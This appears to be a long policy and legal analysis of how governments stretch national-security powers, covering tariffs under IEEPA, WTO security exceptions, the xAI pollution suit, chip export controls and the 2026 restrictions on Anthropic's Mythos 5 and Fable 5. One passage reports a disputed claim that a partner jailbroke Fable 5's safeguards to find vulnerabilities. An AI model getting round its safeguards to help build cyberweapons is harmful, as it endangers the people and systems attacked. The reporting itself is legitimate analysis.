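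OpenAI also used the argument about China to support letting developers train models on copyrighted works under fair use, an American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. In its submission, OpenAI called this a matter of national security and argued that the AI race would effectively be over if Chinese developers had unrestricted access to data while American companies lacked fair use. Newspapers and authors were suing OpenAI at the time for training on their work, so the company had an obvious commercial interest in the outcome.

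The security argument for fair use has some force, because better training data can make a model more capable. But it supports access to the data more clearly than free access. Developers could pay for licences, or Congress could set up a compulsory scheme that gave them access and compensated the owners. To justify letting them pay nothing, OpenAI would need to show that licensing would be so expensive or slow that it would seriously harm national security. Otherwise, free access should be justified by an ordinary argument about the costs and benefits of copyright, not by a security claim.

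*Mutually Assured Deregulation* presents quotations but does not count how often each argument appeared or compare the submissions with what the same companies told other audiences. This matters because President Trump had ordered a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", which gave companies seeking favourable rules a clear reason to mention rivalry with China. A company might do so whether or not it thought security was the best reason for its request.

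Earlier examples suggest that the invitation was not the only cause. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony said that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The company was then defending its size in a debate over competition law, not its freedom to train models in a debate over AI safety. Firms can easily reuse the argument about Chinese competition in different disputes, which is a reason to ask what it adds in each.

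Researchers could investigate this by comparing one company's requests across settings. If the company asks a competition authority, a copyright office and a defence committee for the same policy but gives each a different reason, security is probably not its main motive. If it changes the policy it asks for when the threat changes, its security justification is more credible. Neither pattern would prove what executives believe, but both would be more informative than quotations from documents written for one audience.

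### Scoring the aims of AI policies

Reading every proposal closely becomes impractical when legislatures introduce hundreds of AI bills. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) built a tool that scores a policy's text on five goals: national security, safety and security, civil and human rights, competition, and industrial policy. Because it scores national security separately from safety, the tool is useful for checking whether a safety proposal has taken on another emphasis.

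For each goal, Carvão and colleagues wrote a rubric that lists topics and gives each a weight. In the safety rubric, testing and evaluation counts for 25 per cent and whistleblower protection for 10 per cent. The industrial policy rubric gives 25 per cent to jobs and training, 20 per cent each to research investment and domestic manufacturing, and smaller weights to computing infrastructure, energy and global competitiveness. The researchers calibrated the tool on 91 model policies, including 20 for safety and 19 for national security, and interviewed 24 experts about the goals and rubrics. They then tried it on 883 American government documents from a database at Georgetown University.

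Part of the analysis uses cosine similarity, a standard way of comparing texts. The computer represents a policy and a rubric topic as lists of numbers, *a* and *b*, and calculates

cos θ = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

A result close to 1 means that the lists point in nearly the same direction, so the texts probably deal with similar subjects. It does not mean that the policy would achieve the goal, or even that the policy supports the goal. A bill to abolish safety testing could use much of the same vocabulary as a bill to require it.

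Several experts pointed out that national security, safety and civil rights overlap, because they are often different views of the same risk. Some wanted the goals kept further apart, while others thought the overlap was informative. Carvão and colleagues agreed with the second group and let a policy score highly on several goals at once. This is sensible for describing a bill, but it makes expansion harder to detect. A rule on models that could help terrorists make a biological weapon belongs under both safety and national security, so a reader can infer little from high scores on both about whether its aim has changed.

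The weights also affect the scores. With a simple weighted total, a bill that dealt thoroughly with domestic manufacturing and nothing else could earn only 20 per cent of the industrial policy score, while one that mentioned every topic briefly might do better. One expert worried that the rubrics could therefore encourage too much intervention. Another respondent, who worked on national security, wanted national security removed as a goal because of the risk of errors in high-stakes matters. Carvão and colleagues accept that no such scoring can be neutral, so they published their rubrics and code for others to change.

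Scoring successive versions of the same measure is the most promising way to use this method to study expansion. If a bill began with high scores for safety and low scores for industrial policy, and amendments reversed the two, a reader could trace the change in emphasis to particular clauses. The scores will not change, however, if officials apply the same text differently. Carvão and colleagues measure statutory language, and the experts they interviewed warned that funding and enforcement often decide what a law does in practice.

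Researchers could also score a law separately from the speeches in favour of it. Scoring section 213 this way would have shown speeches about terrorism and a text that covered every federal crime. A similarly large gap in an AI bill would give legislators a reason to narrow the text before they vote.

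## What court and trade rulings show

A gap between a law's text and the speeches made in its favour also matters in court, because judges mostly go by the text. A judge reviewing a security measure can ask whether the law grants the power the government used, and whether the threat is real. Courts are far more willing to rule on the power, since interpreting statutes is their ordinary work. They tend to leave assessing the threat to ministers, who see the intelligence and are held responsible if an attack happens.

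In December 2004, Britain's highest court ruled on Part 4 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, which let the home secretary detain foreign terrorist suspects indefinitely without trial. Eight of the nine judges accepted, some with misgivings, that an emergency threatened the life of the nation. The court still ruled against the detention power, because it left British suspects at liberty even when they posed the same danger. The judges could find that the measure did not fit the threat without reassessing the intelligence about that threat.

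### The emergency tariffs

IEEPA, the American emergency powers law of 1977, applies when the president declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. In early 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs from Canada, Mexico and China and over persistent trade deficits. He imposed tariffs of 25 per cent on most Canadian and Mexican goods, 10 per cent on most Chinese goods, and at least 10 per cent on imports from all trading partners. By April the total rate on most Chinese goods had reached 145 per cent.

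On 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorise tariffs. The government had relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", which stand 16 words apart in a long list of powers. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that the list has nine verbs and never mentions tariffs or duties, which Congress names when it means to delegate them. The government could not identify any other statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. IEEPA's power to regulate also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax. No president had used the law for tariffs in nearly 50 years.

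Roberts and two other justices also relied on the "major questions doctrine", under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress before it claims a power of great economic or political importance. The other three in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting with two colleagues, argued that a tariff is an obvious way to regulate imports. An appeals court had upheld President Nixon's 1971 tariff of 10 per cent on almost all imports under the Trading with the Enemy Act. Two years after that ruling, Congress copied the Act's wording on regulating imports into IEEPA.

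The Nixon tariff is a serious problem for the majority's argument. Roberts answered that one limited ruling from a specialised court had not settled what the words meant, and that Congress had hardly approved of how presidents used the 1917 act. A House committee reported in 1977 that presidents had turned part of the act "into something quite different from what was envisioned in 1917". This was an expansion of aim, and Congress passed IEEPA partly to limit it.

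The Court did not examine whether the emergencies were genuine. The government argued that judges could not review the president's emergency declaration. Roberts, in a passage that only two other justices joined, treated that argument as a reason to read the statute strictly, and quoted a 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". He noted that dozens of IEEPA emergencies were still in force, including the first, which dated from the Iranian hostage crisis. The Court of International Trade had come closer to examining the facts in 2025, when it ruled that the drug tariffs did not "deal with" trafficking, as the statute required them to, because they only put pressure on foreign governments to act.

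### How the government replaced the tariffs

Within hours of the ruling, Trump turned to Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, according to Anadolu's *Why Trump's temporary global tariffs are expiring and what comes next*. Customs officers stopped collecting the IEEPA tariffs at midnight on 24 February and began collecting a 10 per cent surcharge one minute later, as Mondaq's *Return Of The Tariffs* describes. The surcharge could last only until 24 July unless Congress extended it, so officials also prepared tariffs under Section 301 of the same act.

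| Law | Stated reason | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | Emergencies over drugs and trade deficits | None on rate or duration, as the government read it |
| Section 122 | Balance-of-payments problems | 15 per cent, and 150 days unless Congress agrees to more |
| Section 301 | Unfair foreign practices, such as tolerating forced labour | Investigation, public comment and hearings; four years, renewable |

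One Section 301 investigation covered 60 countries, which supply 99 per cent of American imports, over claims that they did too little to stop trade in goods made with forced labour. Truck News' *Trump races clock to rebuild US tariff wall* reports that trade lawyers expected the administration to have replacement tariffs ready before the July deadline. Kavanaugh had already written that other laws might justify most of the tariffs, and that the majority had therefore in essence decided only that the president "checked the wrong statutory box".

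Blocking one power therefore shifted the policy to others, which is consistent with the cost model for an official with a fallback. But the defeat reduced the government's revenue and took away the president's ability to change rates overnight. Monthly tariff revenue had peaked at more than $31.4 billion in October 2025, and in June 2026 refunds exceeded revenue by $25.6 billion.

The replacement tariffs are better evidence of motive than the ruling. A government that keeps broad tariffs while changing its official reason from drugs and trade deficits to international payments and then to forced labour probably has another main goal, and revenue is a likely one. The government told the justices that the tariffs could reduce the national deficit by $4 trillion, and after losing the case it promised to recover the money by other means.

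### Deference under Section 232

Courts have been much more accommodating where Congress wrote a security power broadly. In *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the president to charge licence fees on imported oil under Section 232. That section lets the president take the action "he deems necessary" to adjust imports, and it mentions duties. The majority in *Learning Resources* relied on both differences from IEEPA to explain why the oil ruling did not help the government.

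The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for trade cases, has since upheld most of what presidents have done under Section 232. In *Transpacific Steel* (2021) it let Trump double the steel tariff on Turkey after the statute's deadlines for acting had passed. In *PrimeSource* (2023) it let him extend the steel tariffs to products such as nails. In *USP Holdings* (2022) importers objected that the Commerce Department had not found an imminent threat. The court interpreted the statute as not requiring one, but it would not weigh the evidence behind the department's finding or decide how much steel the country needed.

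### The World Trade Organization's security exception

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules contain a security exception, Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. It lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war "or other emergency in international relations". The United States has long argued that the exception is self-judging, meaning each state decides for itself whether it applies.

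A WTO panel first ruled on the exception in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019). Ukraine had complained that Russia was stopping Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory to reach Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia said the panel had no power to review a security claim, and the United States took a similar position. The panel disagreed, holding that whether an emergency exists is a matter of fact. It found that relations between the two countries since 2014, which included armed conflict, clearly qualified as an emergency.

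The panel then left Russia to define its own security interests, provided it did so in good faith and its measures could plausibly protect them. Russia won on that basis. But the panel added that good faith rules out relabelling ordinary trade interests as security interests. It also said that the further an emergency is from armed conflict, the more detail a state must give in explaining its security interests.

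In December 2022 other panels applied this approach to the American steel and aluminium tariffs of 2018, in cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. They ruled against the United States because the global surplus of steelmaking capacity was not serious enough to count as an emergency in international relations. The US government rejected the rulings and said the WTO had no authority to second-guess a member's security decisions. It then appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had been unable to hear cases since 2019 because the United States was blocking new appointments. This left the rulings without legal force.

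Good arguments support the American position. A government will not show its intelligence to a trade panel, and it will probably ignore a ruling against a measure it thinks vital, which would weaken the system. But if the exception were wholly self-judging, any member could escape any trade commitment by mentioning security. An American delegate gave a similar warning during the drafting in 1947, saying that an exception could not be so broad that countries would use it for commercial purposes.

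American courts upheld the same steel tariffs that WTO panels ruled against, largely because the legal texts differ. Section 232 requires officials to consider the economic welfare of domestic industries, while the part of the WTO exception at issue requires a war or a comparable emergency. The Regulatory Review's *Trade Regulation by Emergency* (2026) argues that WTO rules can no longer restrain unilateral tariffs, so domestic law has to do more to limit them. *Learning Resources* shows that domestic law can limit them to some extent, but American judges have been less willing than the WTO panels to examine whether an emergency exists.

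### The xAI turbines

A government can also use a security argument to stop other people from enforcing a law. In April 2026 the civil rights organisation NAACP sued xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that power its Colossus 2 data centre in nearby Memphis. The Clean Air Act lets private groups bring such "citizen suits" against polluters. State regulators had decided that the turbines needed no permit, but the NAACP alleges that xAI lacks permits and pollution controls that the law requires. The group asked the court for penalties of $124,426 a day and an order to stop the turbines until xAI complied.

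On 15 June the government asked to join the case and have it dismissed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) argues that the suit threatens the power supply for Grok, xAI's AI model. A Pentagon official said Grok was one of only three such models suitable for critical work on secret and top-secret networks. He also said it had helped American forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours in the war with Iran.

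The department told the court that its reasons did not determine the outcome and were unsuitable for judges to review, because the executive may end any citizen suit that it thinks conflicts with federal policy. David Uhlmann, a former enforcement official at the Environmental Protection Agency, warned that this argument would let any administration protect its favoured industries, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration defends Musk's xAI data centers in court*. A department spokesman replied that officials balance security against other public interests every day, without favouring any company.

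*Trump's Justice Department urges court to throw out pollution lawsuit* (Paddison, 2026) reports that Michael Gerrard, a professor of environmental law, said the government was not even disputing the NAACP's allegations. A lawyer for the NAACP said the request to dismiss the lawsuit had nothing to do with national security and was meant to protect wealthy technology companies. *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit* (AP, 2026) notes that Musk had given more to Trump's presidential campaign than any other donor. This is a reason for suspicion, but it does not show that the security claim is a pretext, since the armed forces do use Grok.

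A more useful question is how much the lawsuit could harm the armed forces. The Pentagon said that a shortage of energy or computing power for Grok would severely affect its tools. To make a convincing security case, it would need to show that the military version depends on these turbines, and that neither pollution controls nor other computing capacity could solve the problem. Congress also considered security when it wrote the Clean Air Act, which lets the president exempt a plant from limits on hazardous pollutants for up to two years if the necessary technology is unavailable and national security requires it. That exemption covers only part of the NAACP's case, but unlike the power the department claimed, it has conditions.

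The government tried to appeal in September, before the trial judge, Debra Brown, had ruled, and she later called the attempt premature (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). On 19 October, she allowed the government to join the case but not to end it. She found no "fairly possible" reading of the Act that gave it the right to end the case (quoted in Earthjustice, *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court*, 2026). According to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*, she also wrote that she did not consider the national security concerns relevant. The government responded with a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that it can end the suit (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026).

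On 30 October Brown also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* reports that she rejected xAI's claims that the turbines were exempt because they were mobile and that citizen suits are unconstitutional. She had not yet decided whether xAI broke the law or whether the turbines must stop in the meantime. A month later the government asked her for permission to appeal the October decision on the government's own request, according to Setty's (2026) *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*.

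### Measures that escape judgment

Few security measures reach a judge. A challenger needs the right to sue, enough money, and the willingness to antagonise a government that may also be a customer or regulator. Some companies sue, as Anthropic did after the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, but others negotiate or give in. The parties also tend to settle or drop cases with an obvious outcome. The share of cases that governments lose is therefore a poor estimate of how often they stretch their powers.

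Secrecy limits what outsiders can learn even from a completed case. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell wind farm projects near a US Navy site in Oregon. Two years later an appeals court ruled that the procedure had been unfair because Ralls should have been able to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. By statute, the judges could not review the president's decision itself, so the ruling doesn't show whether the wind farms were dangerous.

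Rulings can also come too late to prevent much of what a government or company wanted. The IEEPA tariffs lasted about a year, and the steel tariffs had been in place for more than four years when the WTO panels ruled against them. In Southaven, xAI had 27 turbines when the NAACP sued in April and 57 by mid-May.

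## Export controls on AI chips and AI models

Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to limit China's access to the chips that train and run AI models. In June 2026 it also applied them to two American models, and their developer withdrew both worldwide. The main legal basis in each case was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

### The aim of the 2022 chip controls

The chip controls began with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which started to take effect on 7 October. The rule came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export licensing within the Commerce Department. The bureau wanted to restrict China's access to advanced computing for "its military modernization, including nuclear weapons development", and for intelligence work and surveillance. It described China using supercomputers to design missiles and speed up military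 decisions, and using AI to track its citizens. The rule required exporters to get licences to send China advanced chips, computers containing them and some chipmaking equipment, and the bureau would refuse most applications for the chips.

This statement of purpose does not mention keeping American companies ahead. But in September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, calls this a significant change from the earlier sliding-scale approach. Sullivan still promised a "small yard with a high fence", meaning strict controls on only a few technologies. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* concludes that the government designed the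 controls to degrade China's AI capabilities over time.

The goal of a large lead therefore predated the rule, and it was broader than the aim in the rule's text, which was to slow China's weapons programmes. A Chinese hospital's computing cluster is relevant to that narrower aim only if the army might use it, but anything that helps Chinese AI improve is relevant to keeping the largest possible lead. The 2018 act supports both aims because it treats technological leadership as part of national security. The wider aim is therefore best classed as original breadth, although the bureau would have been clearer if it had stated that aim in the rule.

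In October 2023 the bureau extended the controls to many more chips and more chipmaking equipment, though the threat and the country concerned stayed the same. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had kept selling China slightly slower ones. According to a report republished by The Republic of Agora (2025), the bureau found that these gave "nearly comparable AI model training capability". CSIS's *Collateral Damage* describes the extension as closing loopholes.

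### The diffusion rule

In January 2025, in the last days of Biden's term, the Commerce Department issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into tiers and limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy. The rule also controlled the weights of the most capable models, the billions of numbers needed to run a copy. Developers who published their weights were exempt. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that countries in the middle tier might respond by adopting open models and moving away from American control.

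The rule partly extended the reach of earlier controls, which Chinese companies could evade by smuggling chips or renting them abroad. But it also limited sales to countries such as Switzerland and Poland, and the risk of diversion to China only partly explains those limits. They also helped to keep the largest AI projects in the United States and a few close allies, and the White House presented the rule as serving both security and economic strength. To that extent, the aim had moved from denying China military technology to deciding where advanced AI would develop.

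In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, saying the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The official reason was economic, and the administration did not claim in the quoted statement that the threat had diminished.

### Chips as bargaining tools

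CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* (April 2026) calls the shift from narrow controls agreed with allies to the broad unilateral controls of the Biden years "mission creep". It describes how controls escalated in 2025 as the United States and China both used them as leverage. After President Trump raised tariffs in April 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, minerals that many advanced products need. The United States responded with controls on chip design software and on ethane, a raw material for plastics. It imposed them through "is informed" letters, which tell a particular company that it now needs a licence. In June the two sides agreed that China would license rare earth exports, and that the United States would lift its new controls and allow licensed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip.

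Of these measures, the ethane control comes closest to a pretext. Enterprise Products, an American exporter, said the government's notice cited an unacceptable risk of military use in China. CSIS could see no clear connection between ethane and national security, and the government dropped the control within weeks as part of a trade deal. The deal is easier to defend on security grounds, because American arms makers need rare earths too. Even so, officials were now using the controls for leverage, and they chose goods by how much their loss would hurt China.

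The US government had used export controls as bargaining chips before 2025, so CSIS goes too far in claiming that it never had. In 1996 the Clinton administration offered looser encryption controls to companies that would develop key recovery. But that was a bargain with American exporters over another security goal, whereas in 2025 the government bargained with the country the controls were meant to restrain.

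Payments to the government were a further departure. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licences. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, and that the government would receive 25 per cent. Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term had already protested against the H20 sales in a letter quoted by Phenomenal World (2025), warning of damage to America's "economic and military edge". Sullivan called the H200 decision "nuts", according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right*.

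One security argument for selling the chips is that Chinese developers who can buy American chips have less reason to switch to Huawei's, and the United States keeps some influence over what they use. The payments don't strengthen this argument, because giving Washington a share of the price doesn't make a chip less useful to an army. They are also legally questionable, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 act forbids charging fees for licence applications. The administration later structured the 25 per cent payment as a Section 232 tariff on chips that enter the United States before going on to China. The payments therefore clearly expand the aim of the controls from security to revenue. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* argues more broadly that deal-making has displaced American policy on technological competition.

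Brookings defended looser controls by arguing that AI progress had levelled off, so under strict controls American suppliers would lose the world's largest chip market for little benefit. The claim about progress looked wrong six months later, when the government was restricting two models because of their hacking abilities. Strict controls would still reduce American suppliers' revenue, but that justifies selling the chips only if the sales do little military harm.

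| Date | Change | Official reason | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment going to China | Chinese weapons, military AI and surveillance | Starting point |
| October 2023 | More chips and equipment covered | Loopholes in the first rule | Expansion of reach |
| January 2025 | Limits on chip sales to most countries; controls on model weights | Security and economic strength | Mostly reach, partly aim |
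| May 2025 | Withdrawal of the January rule | Burden on American innovation | Narrowing |
| Mid-2025 | Controls on design software and ethane, soon lifted | For ethane, risk of military use in China | Expansion of aim, to leverage |
| August and December 2025 | Chip sales to China in return for payments | American jobs and continued reliance on American chips | Expansion of aim, to revenue |

The United States and China went through another round of escalation and truce in the autumn of 2025. The United States extended its export controls to subsidiaries of Chinese companies on its restricted lists, China replied with sweeping rules on rare earths, and both then suspended the new measures for a year. CSIS reported in April 2026 that all American export control actions that might affect China had in effect been on hold since the truce. Controls already in force still slowed exports. In a CSIS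 survey, 56 per cent of semiconductor and information technology companies said their licence reviews took more than 180 days on average.

Some members of Congress wanted stricter enforcement. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced several export control bills that April, but argues that controls on hardware alone would not stop China from developing advanced AI. Supporters of strict controls also cited more than military aims. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) told a Senate committee that the controls preserve America's technological, economic and security advantages.

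### Whether military and civilian uses can be separated

Defenders of broad chip controls reply that China's military and civilian technology cannot be told apart. The Bureau of Industry and Security made this argument in the 2022 rule. Under a strategy called military-civil fusion, the Chinese government spends heavily to remove barriers between civilian research, commercial industry and defence. Some older American controls applied only when a person knew that their work would contribute to a forbidden use, and fusion makes this harder to know. The bureau therefore required licences even where nobody could determine the precise end use.

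Controls on sales to civilian companies need not be protectionist, because a buyer can use the same chips for an advertising system and a missile simulation, and an American exporter can't check which after delivery. CSIS's figures on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that face special licence requirements, show how far official suspicion spread. Officials added about 10 Chinese companies a year between 2014 and 2018, and 264 in 2024. However, many of the later additions were for helping Russia evade controls, so the increase doesn't reflect only concern about military-civil fusion.

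The argument that civilian and military chips are inseparable justifies broad controls, but it counts against the government taking a share of chip sales. If the chips were inseparable in 2022, they were still inseparable when the payments began. The argument also has no obvious limit, because almost any industrial product can help an army somehow. To limit it, officials would need to estimate how much military capability a particular control denies China and compare that with what China could make or buy elsewhere.

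### Executive Order 14409

American controls had hardly touched AI models, apart from the abandoned rule on weights. This changed after April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told officials to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and told the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

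Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, reports that an earlier draft of the order had allowed 90 days, and that critics feared voluntary review would become licensing. To prevent this, the signed order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. But another clause preserves the existing powers of government departments, and Commerce used one of those powers ten days later.

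### The June letters

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or to Fable 5, a related model already released to the public. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described this as the recall of a product available to hundreds of millions of people.

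Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), his letter cited "significant progress" and a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. He also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees for that model, but did not mention Fable 5. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that he withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

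### Why the legal grounds were new

Lutnick's first letter cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when an export might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

Neither obviously covers a person typing questions into a model. The weights stay on Anthropic's computers, and the user receives only an answer. According to Mondaq, the bureau issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of software as outside export control if no technology or source code changed hands. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to extend the controls to remote access, according to Tech Policy Press' *Technology restrictions have become a central instrument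 of economic statecraft*. The vote suggests that most members thought Commerce lacked this power.

Commerce might reply that access can give away the technology itself. Through distillation, a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds with a comparison to ordinary software. An expert can, with a lot of work, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules do not treat giving the running version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

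Export law also controls information necessary for making certain cyberattack tools, so Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggested that a model's answer containing such information might itself be a controlled export. This argument fits the government's concern better, but the Harvard Law Review notes that the letter named the models, not their answers.

The letter's licence requirement was also unusually broad. It applied to Canadians and Britons as well, although the regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries. Mondaq finds some public evidence for the risk from foreign intelligence services, given the models' reported abilities, but no precedent for a worldwide requirement on that ground. The 2022 chip rule was narrower, since its new licence requirement for chips did not apply to sharing controlled technology with foreigners inside the United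 States.

The chip rule also shows why process became an issue. In 2022 the bureau avoided using the 2018 act's section on emerging technologies because, it said, the matter was urgent and the section would require public notice and comment. In 2026 Commerce relied on that section by private letter. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Republicans and two Democrats in the House asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation steps the section requires. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers. Lutnick withdrew the requirement a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

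In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out the case for the government. Export controls have long covered software and know-how as well as goods. If officials believed that foreigners could unlock dangerous abilities, the cautious choice was to stop access first and settle the technical dispute afterwards. This is a reasonable defence of acting quickly, but the need for speed does not give officials legal authority or explain why they gave Anthropic no written reasons.

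### The disputed trigger

The government did not publish its reasons. Rozenshtein summarises an account by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic, reportedly Amazon, had shown that it could "jailbreak" Fable 5, getting round the safeguards that stop the model from helping with dangerous tasks. He said that the jailbreak could produce a working cyberweapon, and that officials acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

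Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration it reviewed, the technique had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The American and British governments had helped test the safeguards before release, and no tester had found a universal way to defeat them.

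Other facts are also in dispute. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) mentions a security researcher who saw the work and considered it defensive research, not a jailbreak. He also mentions a single-source report that officials were partly worried that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this with it. If the report is right, the order looks much more like ordinary export control, because the danger came from a foreign adversary.

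Hoefer distinguishes two standards the government might have been applying. Under an incremental-risk standard, officials restrict a model only if it adds materially to what an adversary can already do. Under a capability standard, they can restrict any model that has a dangerous ability, even if rival models have it too. Anthropic's defence depends on the incremental-risk standard. The capability standard is easier to administer and lets officials act before an ability spreads, but it could cover nearly every frontier model.

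Anthropic's comparison with other models shows that the flaws in the demonstration were easy to find, but it doesn't rule out a determined attacker getting something worse from the same technique. On the other hand, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, which is odd if the danger was as grave as Sacks claimed.

### Reach, aim or poor process

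If the purpose was to keep foreign intelligence services from using a powerful hacking tool, the June order was an expansion of reach. Export controls had long had this aim, but the order applied it to a new kind of product, a new activity and every foreign national. The threat had changed too, since models this capable at hacking were only a few months old. The order was not a case of original breadth, because the legal text probably never allowed the government to control mere access.

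Sacks's account suggests a somewhat different purpose. He says officials first asked Anthropic to fix the model or withdraw it altogether. Withdrawal would protect the public from American criminals as well as foreign spies, but export law does not cover Americans using an American product at home. If officials knew that Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, they were using export law as a power to recall unsafe products. That would be conversion in Mahoney and Thelen's sense, and it would expand the law's aim, though towards public safety rather than profit or politics.

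A recall power may well be justified in itself. Anthropic said in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in a statute. Under the fifth step of the test, the goal is therefore defensible without being labeled an export control, but the government had no obvious statute for pursuing it.

Critics suspected that the June order was motivated by hostility to Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded to the order by celebrating Anthropic's removal from his department. Adam Thierer, quoted in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), said that the administration's priority seemed to have become "taking down Anthropic". But the restrictions ended after 18 days, and within two weeks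 of imposing them the government had also asked Anthropic's main rival to limit a release. Both facts fit a general concern about hacking better than a campaign against one company, though they don't rule out hostility as a reason for treating Anthropic more harshly.

The end of the dispute also resembles the chip bargains. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce dropped the requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The published parts of the letters do not show whether these commitments repaired the flaw, and so served the control's aim, or mainly secured Anthropic's cooperation on future releases. In the latter case, the government used an export control to obtain something that the executive order described as voluntary.

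### Licensing in practice

On 26 June, the day of the Mythos exemptions, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch and was limiting it at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts these events and argues that the June order against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer.

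Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August, but the White House decided to keep it secret, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, again called the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who could see it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments.

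The last of these questions directly concerns the framework's aim. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5, so a ban on sharing could mean that fewer people check a model for dangers. Such a ban would make much more sense as a way to keep an American advantage than as a safety measure.

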